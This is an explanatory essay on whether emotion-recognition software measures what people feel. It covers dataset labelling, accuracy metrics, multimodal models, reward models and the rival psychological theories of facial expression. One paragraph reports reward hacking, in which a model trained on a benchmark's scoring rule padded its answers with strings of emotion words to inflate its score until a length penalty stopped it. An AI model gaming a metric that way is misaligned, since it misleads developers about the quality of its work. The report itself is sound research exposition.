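# Does automatic emotion recognition from faces and voices measure what people feel?

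## What does an emotion-recognition system measure?

Automatic emotion recognition is the use of software to assign emotions to people from recordings of their faces, voices or both. It is a branch of affective computing, a field that aims to build devices that can recognise, interpret and simulate human emotion. Researchers propose uses for it in education, mental health, security, entertainment and computer interface design. Its central component is an emotion classifier, a model that turns a face image, video or voice recording into emotion labels or scores. The classifier's output for one person at one time is an emotion reading. People dispute whether a reading shows what the person feels, partly because psychologists disagree about how closely expression follows feeling, and partly because of how engineers train the classifiers.

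Suppose a company pays a woman to rate a chatbot's answers while a webcam records her face. She reads one answer, smiles, and gives it two stars out of five.

Her felt emotion is what she experienced as she read. She may have been amused by a silly mistake in the answer, embarrassed, or just glad that her shift was nearly over. Other people can usually find out only from her self-report, her own statement or rating of what she felt. Her expression is the movement of her face, whatever caused it. In a spoken exchange, it would also include the sound of her voice. A perceived emotion is the emotion an observer attributes to someone from their expression, as when a colleague watches the clip and thinks she looks happy. If the colleague enters "happy" in a dataset, it becomes an observer label. The two stars are a rating, a score she gives the chatbot's answer rather than a report of her own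 feelings.

This case is ordinary, since people often smile at bad answers. The smile and the star rating conflict only if we assume that the smile came from pleasure and that the pleasure was about the quality of the answer. An emotion classifier can provide evidence about the first assumption at most, and how good that evidence is depends on what its makers trained it to reproduce.

### The vocabulary of emotion readings

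Someone has to choose how to describe emotions before software can output them. The simplest choice is a list of categories. The usual starting point is the psychologist Paul Ekman's list of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and many datasets add contempt and a neutral class. Other systems output numbers, which can express degrees and in-between states that a short list of words cannot. These numbers measure valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). Speech researchers often add dominance, which runs from weak to strong.

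Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen developed the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in the 1970s to describe visible movements of the face without naming any emotion. Each movement is an action unit with a number: action unit 4 lowers the brow, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 raises the corners of the lips. A coder who writes "6 + 12" for the rater's smile has described her face but made no claim about her mood. A separate set of rules links movements to emotions, and that inference could be wrong even if the coder recorded the movements correctly. One such set, EMFACS, treats 6 + 12 as a sign of happiness, according to *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017).

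For numerical scores such as valence, the common measure of agreement is the correlation coefficient, r. It is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Its square is the share of the variance in one set that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variance, not half. Because a correlation describes a whole set of cases, it can be fairly high even when many single predictions are badly off.

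Engineers often prefer the concordance correlation coefficient, which is stricter than the Pearson correlation, r. If x and y are the two sets of scores, with means μ and standard deviations σ, it equals 2rσₓσᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²). A system whose valence scores are all half a point too high can still have an r of 1, but its concordance falls below 1.

### From a recording to a score

The face classifier that Mollahosseini and colleagues built is old for the field, but its steps are still typical. It starts with a photograph or a frame of video. Face-detection software draws a box around the face, and another program marks 66 landmark points on it, which many systems use to align faces. The software then crops the face and scales it to 256 by 256 pixels. The cropped image goes to a neural network called AlexNet, which has five layers that filter the image and three that combine the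 results. Neural networks learn their own features during training, whereas older systems computed features that engineers had designed by hand, such as the direction of the edges in each small patch of the image.

The last layer produces one raw number xᵢ for each of eight categories. The softmax function turns these into positive scores that add up to one, pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), and the category with the highest score becomes the reading. Because the eight scores must add up to one, even a bored or confused face is scored as a mix of these categories, although neither "bored" nor "confused" is among them.

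Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores fit the labels. For each photograph, the software computes a loss. In the basic version this is −log p, where p is the network's score for the category the annotator chose, so a higher score gives a smaller loss. The software then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for the whole collection, in this case twenty times. For valence and arousal, the last layer has a single output, and the loss is the squared difference between that output and the annotator's number. Neither calculation uses what the person in the photograph felt.

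A system's output depends partly on engineering choices that have little to do with faces. The AffectNet annotators had labelled 146,198 faces happy and only 5,135 contemptuous. A network trained on those raw proportions almost never identified contempt correctly. When the researchers penalised errors on rare categories more heavily, the network correctly labelled 54% of the contemptuous faces in the test set, but it also labelled 12% of the happy ones contemptuous. If an observer would have called the rater's smile happy, there would have been about a one in eight chance that this network labelled it contemptuous.

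A voice classifier follows the same plan. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) describe a current one in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus*. They convert the audio to a single channel with 16,000 samples a second and cut it into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, because shorter turns give listeners too little to judge by and the emotion may change during longer ones. Earlier voice classifiers used hand-designed acoustic descriptors. Newer ones start from an encoder, a large network already trained on a lot of unlabelled speech, which converts the sound wave into lists of numbers. The encoders that Busso and colleagues tried have 24 layers and about 310 million weights. They added two small layers that output scores for eight emotions, then trained the whole network on listeners' labels. They trained separate outputs for valence, arousal and dominance, using a loss based on concordance.

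### Where the labels come from

So what a classifier measures depends mostly on its labels. Campolo's *Labels and Emotions* traces how this came about. In a 1969 study, Ekman and two co-authors started with some 3,000 posed photographs and kept those that, in their judgement, showed a single pure emotion. They then asked people in several countries to choose one of six emotion words for each photograph. Matching pictures to words in this way has the same form as a supervised machine learning task, in which a model trains on examples with known answers.

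The two fields met formally at a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, which produced a report in 1992. Ekman estimated that coders, after about 100 hours of training, needed an hour to code each minute of video with FACS. The computer scientists at the meeting thought that neural networks might take over the coding. The report sketches a network that receives a face as 900 grey values and corrects its output label step by step, and the systems above work in recognisably the same way. The participants lacked a large database of labelled faces, and researchers spent the following decades building such databases.

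Campolo argues that the experimental format of Ekman's theory of emotion made it unusually easy to automate, without judging whether the theory is true. Campolo also observes that machine-learning researchers came to treat a network's success at predicting labels as evidence that it had found the underlying causes of the expression. That inference looks weak, because a network could predict the label "happy" perfectly on posed photographs by learning only how people pose happiness.

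Posed expressions were the first big source of labels. For RAVDESS, a widely used set of 7,356 clips, researchers told 24 actors which emotions to produce, so each label records what the actor was asked to express. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) still treats it as a valuable benchmark but acknowledges that acted speech may lack the complexity and spontaneity of real emotional speech. Posed facial expressions can also differ from unposed ones in which muscles move, how strongly they move and their timing, according to research that Mollahosseini and colleagues cite.

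Dissatisfied with acting, researchers turned to recordings from everyday life and had observers label them. AffectNet is the standard example for faces. Its creators ran 1,250 queries in six languages, such as "furious young lady", through three search engines and collected more than a million images of faces. They hired and trained twelve annotators at the University of Denver, who labelled 450,000 of the images by category, valence and arousal. For budget reasons, only one annotator labelled each image. The search words were a poor guide to what the annotators saw. They labelled 12% of the images from anger queries as angry and 30% as happy. The annotation program also steered the numerical scores by displaying a warning whenever the valence or arousal fell outside a preset range for the chosen category, though annotators could override it. The researchers did not ask the people in the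 photographs what they felt, and in most cases could not have done so.

MSP-Podcast has richer labels of the same kind. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026) calls it the largest speech emotion dataset to date. The final release contains 409 hours of English speech from more than 3,600 speakers, cut into 267,905 turns. At least five listeners judged each turn. They chose one main emotion, ticked any others they heard, and rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7. The emotion with the most votes becomes the category label, and the average rating becomes the label for each numerical scale.

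Busso and colleagues judged the quality of their labels by how well labelers agreed. After finding what looked like bots among their online workers, they removed 430 workers and nearly 45,000 annotations for low agreement with others. They hired students as replacements and sent them weekly reports that ranked them on how well they matched their fellow students. Those who fell below a threshold had to re-label difficult clips and then look at what the others had chosen. These steps make the labels more consistent, but they don't test whether the listeners are right about the speaker.

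Annotators are often explicitly instructed to label the emotions they perceive. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025), a benchmark for speech, told its expert annotators to decide whether an emotion "appears to be present" and to go by their own perception of the audio. Sometimes software supplies the labels instead. In *The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (2026), the labels for how speakers influence each other's emotions come from another speech model, so a system that does well on them has reproduced that model's outputs.

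Some datasets include the recorded person's own account of their feelings, but they are small. In DEAP, 32 participants rated their reactions to music videos. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) describes MuSE, one of a few speech corpora that contain both speakers' self-reports and labels from other people. Self-report is an imperfect standard too, but it comes from the person who had the feeling.

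### What a high score means

If a developer reports that a face classifier is 92% accurate, its output matched the dataset's label for 92 photographs in 100. In the big collections of everyday images, observers chose those labels, so the figure doesn't show how often the system correctly identifies what people are feeling.

Two AffectNet annotators independently labelled the same 36,000 images and chose the same category for 60.7% of them. Agreement was highest for happy faces, at about 80%, compared with 61% for fear and 51% for neutral. Their scores correlated at 0.82 for valence (68% of the variance) and 0.57 for arousal (32%). The network's predictions correlated with the labels at 0.60 for valence and 0.54 for arousal. On arousal, the software therefore agreed with an annotator almost as well as a second annotator did, which is a real achievement, although the annotators' limited agreement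 makes this an undemanding standard.

The test set also came from these 36,000 images, so Mollahosseini and colleagues had to settle the disagreements. If one of the two annotators had picked the emotion in the original search query, the researchers used that label. In the other disagreements, about 70% of them, they picked one of the two labels at random. Roughly 28% of the doubly labelled images therefore got a randomly chosen label. To get a perfect score on such a test, a classifier would have to match these random choices.

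Listeners disagree at least as much. Kappa, a common measure of agreement on categories, is (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the main emotion in MSP-Podcast, kappa is 0.41. Busso and colleagues consider this high for natural speech with eight classes, and they may well be right, but 48,180 turns, or 18% of the corpus, still had no winning label.

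The scores also depend on the choice of recordings. Most podcast speech sounds neutral, so the team used existing emotion classifiers to find turns likely to be emotional and sent those to the listeners. Because this could bias the corpus, they made a second test set from 117 podcasts without that filter. On this set, the listeners' kappa drops to 0.29, and the best network's score for valence, where 1 is perfect, drops from 0.72 to 0.55. For categories, the team reports F1, which combines the share of a system's predictions that match the label with the share of labelled cases it finds. Averaged over the eight emotions, F1 falls from 0.30 to 0.21. The lower figures are probably the better guide to everyday use, because unfiltered speech is closer to what a deployed system would process.

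Observer labels are appropriate when the goal is to measure perceived emotion, for instance when engineers want a synthetic voice to sound cheerful, or when a call centre wants to know which customers sound angry. Busso and colleagues recommend their corpus for studying how people perceive emotion. Observers may also be mostly right about what people feel, in which case a system that agrees with them would be mostly right too. But a benchmark that scores systems against observer labels cannot show that the observers are right, however high the scores.

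### Language models that describe emotions

Since about 2025, much of the research has moved to multimodal language models, which take in images, sound and text and produce text. Their output can include reasons for a reading and emotions outside a fixed list. *Facial-R1*, by Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), builds on a general vision-language model with seven billion weights. It lists the action units in a face, then generates a short explanation and an emotion label. It matches the labels for 65.2% of test images in AffectNet and 92.1% in RAF-DB, another collection of everyday photographs. GPT-4o, an older general model not trained specifically for the task, matched 48.9% and 62.7%.

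When such a system explains why raised cheeks indicate joy, the explanation adds no separate evidence about the person, although it makes the system look more like a judge of character than AlexNet did. The explanation is a by-product of training the model to match observers' labels. In the main training stage, the model receives a reward of 1 when its emotion word matches the dataset's label and 0 otherwise, plus a further reward for naming the labelled action units. To produce more training examples, Wu and colleagues gave the model the correct labels and had it write reasoning that led to them.

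For video with sound, *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result so far on MER-UniBench, a benchmark that pools nine datasets. Given sound, pictures and a transcript, the model averages 79.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for its predecessor. Its scores range from 63.1 on MELD, which consists of scenes from a television series, to 93.8 on another dataset. The model may use any emotion word, and the scoring uses "emotion wheels", diagrams that group related words, so that a synonym of the label counts as a match. The average falls to 76.0 without the sound and to 77.2 without the pictures. The model has the transcript in every condition, so these figures don't show how much a face or a voice conveys without the words.

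In that project, Lian and colleagues trained the model directly on the benchmark's scoring rule, and it began to produce long strings of emotion words. Extra words raised the chance of matching the label, and synonyms did not lower the score. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not want. Penalizing length stopped it and lowered the score by less than one point.

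The newest tests at least distinguish more clearly between the emotion a recording expresses and the emotion it evokes in viewers or listeners. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), for example, scores models on each separately.

### When authors label themselves

In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people themselves which emotions they had expressed, though in written posts rather than faces or voices. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who submitted 729 of their posts from the previous twelve months. For each post, the participant ticked every emotion it expressed from a list of 27 plus "neutral". A little under half of the posts were text only, and the others combined text with images.

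Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. The researchers combined the votes within each group and compared the result with the author's own choice.

Agreement with the authors' own labels was poor, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Average F1 across emotions was 0.28 for the dissimilar strangers, 0.32 for the similar ones and 0.40 for the models. Most of the models' lead came from identifying 50% of the emotions that authors had ticked, compared with 29% for the similar strangers. Posts containing words such as "happy" or "thank you" led to few errors. Errors tended to occur on posts with few emotional cues, such as one in which an author introduced a pet dove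 and ticked love, excitement and optimism, or on Reddit replies shown without their thread. Many authors also ticked "neutral" for posts that looked emotional to everyone else.

It is unclear how far this result applies to faces and voices. Text lacks tone and movement, which might help observers, and a list of 28 options makes exact matches hard. The posts' authors reported what a post expressed, sometimes months later, which is not quite what they felt when they wrote it. Li and colleagues also suspect that some of the authors' labels were careless. Yet the strangers answered nearly the same question about the same posts and still gave different answers. The study shows at least that researchers need to measure whether annotators agree with the person they are labeling, rather than assume it because the annotators are human, numerous or similar to that person.

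### Ratings and reward models

The rater's two stars are used in a different kind of training, called training on human feedback. Chatbot developers collect ratings, either scores or choices between two answers, and use them to change how the chatbot responds. People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. For choices between two answers, the standard method is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The chatbot then answers new questions, the reward model scores its answers, and training changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Where software can check an answer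 directly, as with computer code that passes or fails a test, a simple rule can replace the reward model, and Lian and colleagues note that some methods train on preferences without a separate reward model. Whatever the method, errors in the ratings can pass into the chatbot, including errors caused by the rater state, meaning the rater's mood, stress, attention or fatigue. This process usually uses the two stars but not the smile, so a developer who wanted to include the smile would have to add an emotion reading, either as a separate reward or as a reason to trust the two stars more or less.

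## What do the rival theories say a face or a voice expresses?

A developer who combines the rater's smile with her two-star rating has to assume something about what a smile expresses. Psychologists disagree about this, and their four main theories would justify quite different inferences from the same video clip.

### Basic emotion theory

According to basic emotion theory, humans evolved a small set of distinct emotions, each with its own typical causes, bodily changes and expression. Ekman (1993), in *Facial Expression and Emotion*, counted five with a distinctive universal expression: anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment. He considered the evidence for surprise, contempt and interest far less certain, although many datasets include surprise and contempt.

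The theory allows for variation within each emotion. Ekman and Friesen identified 60 expressions of anger. These share a core configuration that distinguishes them from expressions of fear or disgust, but they probably vary with the strength of the anger, the event that provoked it, and whether the person is controlling or faking it. Ekman also thought of each emotion as a family, so anger includes annoyance, resentment, indignation and rage.

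People who feel the same emotion can look different. Ekman and Friesen explained this with display rules, a culture's norms about who can show which emotions, to whom and when. A shop assistant may smile at a rude customer because the job requires it. Ekman argued that hidden feelings sometimes "leak" in brief fragments of facial or vocal expression that contradict the person's words.

If the rater is angry at the chatbot and has no reason to hide it, her face should therefore show some member of the anger family. Her smile is harder to interpret, because Ekman found that amusement, relief, pride, sensory pleasure and exhilaration share one form of smile. Even if the theory is right and the classifier is perfect, the developer would learn only that she felt one of several pleasant emotions, which could be relief at the end of a shift. The developer would learn even less from a blank face,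 because she may be following a display rule or feeling something that has no distinctive signal, which Ekman thought possible.

He also wrote that when people judge photographs of faces without any context, their answers show what a face can signal, "not what information it typically does signal". Engineers who train classifiers on cropped faces and then use them in daily life assume that faces typically do signal this information, a question he left open.

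### Semantic space theory

The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner kept the idea that expressions carry information about emotions but dropped the short list. In their semantic space theory, an emotional state is a position along many continuous dimensions. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues, including Cowen and Keltner, found dimensions for awkwardness, concentration and doubt as well as for anger and fear. People reliably saw faces that fall between two emotions as blends.

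Researchers in this camp collect ratings on dozens of emotion words and work out statistically how many separate dimensions the ratings contain, rather than choosing the emotions in advance. They think earlier psychologists found only a few dimensions partly because their samples were too small to reveal more.

The theory implies a looser link between one face and one feeling than Ekman's does. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos and asked the viewers what they had felt. Facial movements predicted 12 of the 21 reported dimensions of feeling. But the predictions were accurate only for averages over many viewers and were modest for individuals, even though the researchers had told viewers to use their faces expressively. A single American's reaction captured 14.5% of the variance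 in the average expression, and a single Japanese viewer's captured 3.1%. These figures suggest that a developer could learn something about an audience's reaction to an answer, but much less about an individual rater's.

It is also unclear how many dimensions feelings have. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* reports that a few dimensions were common to people's experiences in all three settings. The paper interprets this to mean that experience itself is fairly simple, and that variety enters when people put it into words. If so, some of the fine distinctions in semantic space may come from the words people use for emotions.

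### Constructionist theory

Constructionists deny that each emotion has a typical expression. In *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, Barrett and Lida distinguish a category such as anger from an instance of it, meaning one person's anger in one situation. Constructionists think the category of anger is more like food than like apples. Apples form a category because they resemble each other physically, but a grasshopper is food in some places and a pest in others, and you can't tell which from its appearance.

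On this account, the brain constantly regulates the body and prepares for action, and it uses concepts learned from past experience to interpret signals from the body and the surroundings. Anger occurs when the brain interprets those signals as anger. Facial movements then depend on what the situation calls for.

In *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions*, Russell (2015) treats "emotion" as an everyday word for episodes in which bodily changes, appraisals, behaviour and experience shift. He doesn't think that a separate thing called anger causes these shifts. Faces also move because people are talking, looking, puzzling over something or imitating each other. His example is a photograph of the basketball player LeBron James, whose face fits the standard description of surprise, but the uncropped picture shows him looking up at the hoop.

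So an angry rater might scowl, laugh or sit still, and a scowling rater might just be puzzled. A classifier could describe the rater's movements and perhaps predict what people in her culture would say about them, but a developer would also need to know about her and her situation to tell what she feels. Barrett and Lida treat this variation as structured rather than random and look for patterns across situations, people and cultures, so a model might still learn one person's habits.

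Russell once proposed that observers rely on the face to tell whether someone feels good or bad, and calm or excited, and use the context to work out the specific emotion. He has since given up part of this proposal, because experiments showed that context outweighs the face even when observers judge whether someone feels good or bad.

### The behavioural ecology view

*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* (Patterson, Fridlund and Crivelli, 2023) suggests that emotion may not be the best way to understand faces. Fridlund developed the behavioural ecology view in the 1990s from research on animal signals. Biologists had once regarded animal displays as automatic reactions. From the 1970s they increasingly saw them as flexible signals that animals use to negotiate with each other, because an animal that kept giving signals that harmed it would not survive long.

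On this view, human facial expressions are tools for influencing people. A smile serves to invite someone to play or be friends, a scowl to pressure them to submit, and a pout to get help or comfort, whatever the person making the face feels. Patterson and colleagues also reject Ekman's idea of leakage. When a parent briefly smiles while scolding a child for raiding the cookie jar, the researchers see two conflicting intentions, to discipline the child and to approve of the child's cleverness.

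This theory still leaves the developer a possible use for a classifier. If you ask a friend about a film and she grimaces, Patterson and colleagues think the grimace is about the film and not about an inner state. By the same reasoning, the rater's grimace might be a comment on the chatbot's answer. A classifier that could recognise such comments would be useful for judging answers, although it would reveal little about the rater's mood. It would still need information about what she was responding to, and a smile could be an attempt to appease someone as easily as a sign of approval.

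People also make faces when they are alone, which is a problem for Fridlund's theory. A 1979 study of bowlers, which Russell treats as a model for this kind of research, supports Fridlund because it found that they rarely smiled when they were happy but not interacting with anyone. Patterson and colleagues account for the remaining solitary faces by arguing that people on their own are often implicitly social, as when they pray, talk to their houseplants or curse at a computer. A person reading a chatbot's answers fits this description well.

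But if any expression made alone can be explained by an imagined audience, it is hard to see what evidence would count against the theory. Russell makes a similar complaint about display rules, which can be invoked whenever a happy person doesn't smile. Researchers can test either idea only if they specify the audience or the rule beforehand.

### The New Guinea studies

Most of the evidence in this dispute concerns a narrower question, whether people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. In a 1969 study, Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen found that observers in literate and preliterate cultures chose the predicted emotion for photographs of faces, with higher agreement in the literate cultures. People who share films and magazines could have learned to agree, so Ekman and Friesen tested people in New Guinea who had had very little contact with the outside world.

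In the procedure Ekman and Friesen published in 1971, a researcher told each person a short story, showed them three faces and asked which one fitted. Penn State's textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the stories. In the sadness story, a man's child has died and he feels very sad. In the fear story, a man is alone in his house without a weapon, a wild pig is standing in the doorway, and he is very afraid that it will bite him.

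Ekman also asked people in New Guinea to pose facial expressions for imagined situations. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* lists prompts that include being about to fight and stepping on a smelly dead pig. The review *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* reports that Americans later recognised the posed faces with high accuracy. This result is harder to dismiss than the story task, because the posers were not choosing from pictures that an American had selected. But they were only imagining the events, so the result still concerns how people think an emotion looks.

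### The forced-choice dispute

Critics focused on the method of asking people to match faces to a few words or stories. Russell argues that this tests matching rather than recognition, because the experimenter has already told people that the face shows one of the listed emotions.

A person can score above chance on an emotion-naming test without recognising any specific emotion. Suppose someone sees only that a face is unpleasant and agitated, and has to choose from happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad. Only afraid, angry and disgusted fit that impression. A guess among these three will be right a third of the time, twice the one-in-six rate of blind guessing. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, use this argument to explain why results above chance may be weak evidence.

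People can also choose a word for a face by elimination. In experiments by Russell and colleagues, children and adults first matched several standard faces to standard words. They then saw an unfamiliar face with a list that included the made-up word "pax", and many chose "pax" as the emotion the face expressed.

Darwin had met the same problem a century earlier. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues recount in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) that he first let people use their own words to name the emotions in photographs, and their answers varied a lot. He then sent missionaries and travellers questions that already contained the emotion word, such as whether shame made people blush.

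Defenders of universality can fairly reply that the forced choice doesn't explain all of the agreement. Ekman points out that Carroll Izard, working independently, let people choose their own words and still found agreement across literate cultures for most emotions. Gendron and colleagues, who dispute universality, found that Americans given no list still named the expected emotion for 73% of faces. The forced choice matters most for people who may not share the categories behind the list, and the claim of universality needs evidence from those people.

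### The Himba, the Hadza and the Trobriand Islanders

Since 2008, researchers have returned to small societies with more varied methods. In a study of the Himba, herders and farmers in Namibia, people sorted photographs of faces into piles. Crivelli and colleagues report that the Himba, without prompting, sorted the faces differently from Westerners, but came closer to the Western piles once the researchers had introduced the emotion concepts. This suggests that the results of earlier studies depended partly on the concepts researchers supplied.

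The Hadza of northern Tanzania still get much of their food by hunting and gathering. Gendron and colleagues showed 43 Hadza adults and 45 Americans six posed faces and asked them to describe each one in their own words. The Hadza gave the expected emotion for 24% of the faces, a third of the American rate. About two-thirds of the Hadza called the scowl angry and 44% called the smile happy, but only 7% called the wide-eyed gasp afraid. Anger was also the emotion word they used most often for the pout, the gasp and the wrinkled nose, so the word was not specific to the scowl.

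These figures probably understate what the Hadza saw. They often described actions where Americans named feelings, and 42% of them said the pouting face was crying. A basic emotion theorist could fairly count that as recognising sadness. Gendron and colleagues disagree, because "crying" describes a behaviour and doesn't show that the speaker inferred any feeling behind it. They also found only 21 clear words for mental states in a Hadza dictionary, which may have limited the answers people could give.

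In a second experiment, each participant heard a story and answered by choosing between two faces instead of using words. When one face looked pleasant and the other unpleasant, 43 of 48 Hadza participants did better than chance. When the faces matched in valence and arousal, as a scowl and a fearful gasp do, only 28 did. But the group as a whole still beat chance on these trials, so valence and arousal alone don't explain the result. Gendron and colleagues suggest that people may have picked the face that suited the situation, such as wide eyes for someone who needs to look carefully, without thinking of an emotion.

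Crivelli and colleagues also used a forced choice and still found large differences. They learned the local languages, and one of them spent 21 months in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. There they showed 68 children and adolescents six faces and asked them to point to the person who felt a given emotion. They did the same with 36 young people on Matemo Island in Mozambique and 113 children in Madrid.

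| Group | Matched the smile to happiness | Range for sadness, anger, fear and disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Trobriand Islands | 58% | 7% to 46% |
| Matemo Island | 56% | 22% to 53% |

The Spanish children made the predicted match on 83% to 100% of trials. Guessing would succeed on about 17%, so most of the island results are well above chance, but they fall far short of what most people would expect from the word "universal".

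Some recent studies support universality. In Burkina Faso, Tracy and Robins found 84% agreement for happiness and 47.5% overall, against a chance level they set at 12.5%. Gendron and colleagues count eleven studies in small societies since 2008. Four supported universality, three of them using a forced-choice task, and the other seven found substantial variation.

Whether this refutes Ekman depends on what he claimed. In 1993, he noted that no picture had led 70% of people in one culture to see one basic emotion and a similar share in another culture to see a different one. That is a very hard test for his theory to fail. The Hadza who saw the fearful gasp mostly disagreed with each other, so no wrong answer came near 70%, and their responses don't count against the theory by this standard. Elsewhere, Ekman required only a simple majority for a counterexample, and Patterson and colleagues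 say the Trobriand Islanders meet that standard, because they see the supposed face of fear as a threat.

The two camps also use the word "universal" differently. Ekman's side calls an expression universal if agreement on it is well above chance in every culture. Patterson and colleagues respond that about 90% of people worldwide are right-handed, a higher rate than the agreement in any of the face studies, and nobody calls right-handedness universal. In a 2014 survey cited by Crivelli and colleagues, a large majority of emotion researchers endorsed universality.

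Researchers have done less of this work on voices. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes a "dialect theory", according to which groups gradually develop their own styles of expressing emotion, much as they develop accents, so people understand their own group best. It notes that almost no one has closely compared how people in different cultures produce emotional sounds. The forced-choice problem also applies to voice studies. Gendron and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made even contrived vocal sounds look like universal signals of invented emotions.

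### Six million videos

Semantic space theorists think both sides have been arguing over too few facial expressions. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 types of expression in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. They then checked which of thousands of contexts, such as weddings or sports competitions, each expression tended to occur in. Each expression had its own pattern of contexts, and these patterns were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

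Keltner told Yasmin Anwar of the University of California, Berkeley, that the result supports Darwin's view that emotional expression is universal. Anwar wrote that people share about 70% of the facial expressions they use in response to different situations. That is a little misleading, because the figure measures how consistently expressions go with contexts, not how many expressions people have in common.

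The study has an advantage over the older ones because nobody posed for an experimenter or chose a word from a list. Google Research's *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (2021) presents it as an analysis of how people use expressions in everyday life, but publicly available videos are an odd sample of everyday life because people decide what to film and post, and often know the camera is on.

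The network also learned its categories from one country's raters. ZME Science reports that English speakers in India supplied the training labels. Brooks and colleagues, two of whom worked on the video study, acknowledge that networks of this kind captured less than half of the variance in expression even in the culture that provided the labels, and that researchers had to discard many outputs because of bias.

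All four theories can explain why an expression would go with the same contexts around the world. Suppose people everywhere smile at weddings. Ekman would say weddings make people happy, Fridlund that weddings are occasions for showing friendliness, and a constructionist that people have learned from each other how to behave at them. The study is strong evidence against the idea that each culture makes up its expressions from scratch, but it can't show what people feel when they make those expressions.

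### Copying faces in six countries

Brooks and colleagues designed their 2024 experiment to fix some of these problems. They collected 4,659 photographs of faces and asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to copy them in front of a webcam, which produced 423,193 copied expressions. Participants also said what they thought the person in each photograph was feeling, using 48 terms for emotions and mental states in their own language. Another 7,957 people then rated the copies made in their own country.

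If observers tend to see old men as angry, a network trained on ordinary photographs may learn to associate anger with age. To prevent this, the researchers had people of different ages, sexes and backgrounds copy each photograph, so the network could predict the ratings only from the facial movement the copies had in common. The network also had a separate output for each term in each country, 288 in all, so its design did not assume that an Ethiopian word meant the same as its English translation.

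To find the dimensions, the researchers compared two tables, X with the network's predictions and Y with people's ratings. Each table had a row for every photograph and a column for every emotion term. The method finds a set of weights α, one for each column, that makes the covariance Cov(Xα, Yα) as large as possible. If the "anger" values in both tables rise and fall together across the photographs, the method can give "anger" a large weight and treat it as a dimension. It then finds further dimensions at right angles to the earlier ones.

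It found 28, and 21 of them had much the same meaning in all six countries. Others varied in meaning, such as one that people in three countries associated with awkwardness, Ethiopians with determination and Venezuelans with craving. Each country's pattern correlated at 0.80 with the average pattern, or 63% of the variance. The remaining 37% reflects some mixture of cultural difference, imperfect translation and sampling error.

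This is probably the best evidence so far that people in distant countries interpret many facial movements in similar ways. It doesn't contradict the Hadza results, because its participants all had webcams and took online surveys, and they may have learned the same expressions from films and social media. Brooks and colleagues also found that several expressions can convey the same emotion and that one expression can convey different emotions to different people, as constructionists have long argued.

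A participant who copied a grieving face and rated it as sad was describing what the face conveys, not reporting what anyone felt, although the study sometimes calls these ratings "self-report". Brooks and colleagues say they were not trying to find out which movements give definitive evidence of an underlying experience.

### Agreement about a face and the feeling behind it

People can agree completely about an expression and still be wrong about its cause. Russell notes that we hear melancholy in the baying of wolves. Even if listeners in every country heard it, their agreement would teach us about human listeners but wouldn't be evidence that the wolves were sad.

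The same gap exists for the rater, and it can be large. Suppose, using invented figures, that she enjoys 20 of every 100 answers she reads and smiles at half of those. She also smiles at a fifth of the other 80, out of embarrassment, politeness or boredom. She then smiles 26 times, 10 of them with enjoyment. Every observer might call all 26 smiles happy, and a classifier trained on those observers' labels could score 100% on a test. It would still be right about her enjoyment only 38% of the time. The developer wants P(enjoyment | smile), which equals P(smile | enjoyment) × P(enjoyment) / P(smile). Recognition studies measure P(observer says "happy" | smile), which is not a term in that equation.

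According to Gendron and colleagues, basic emotion theorists hold that making and reading expressions evolved together as one signalling system. If that is true, widespread agreement about what a face expresses is evidence about what the person feels, since people would be unlikely to have evolved to read a signal that carried no information.

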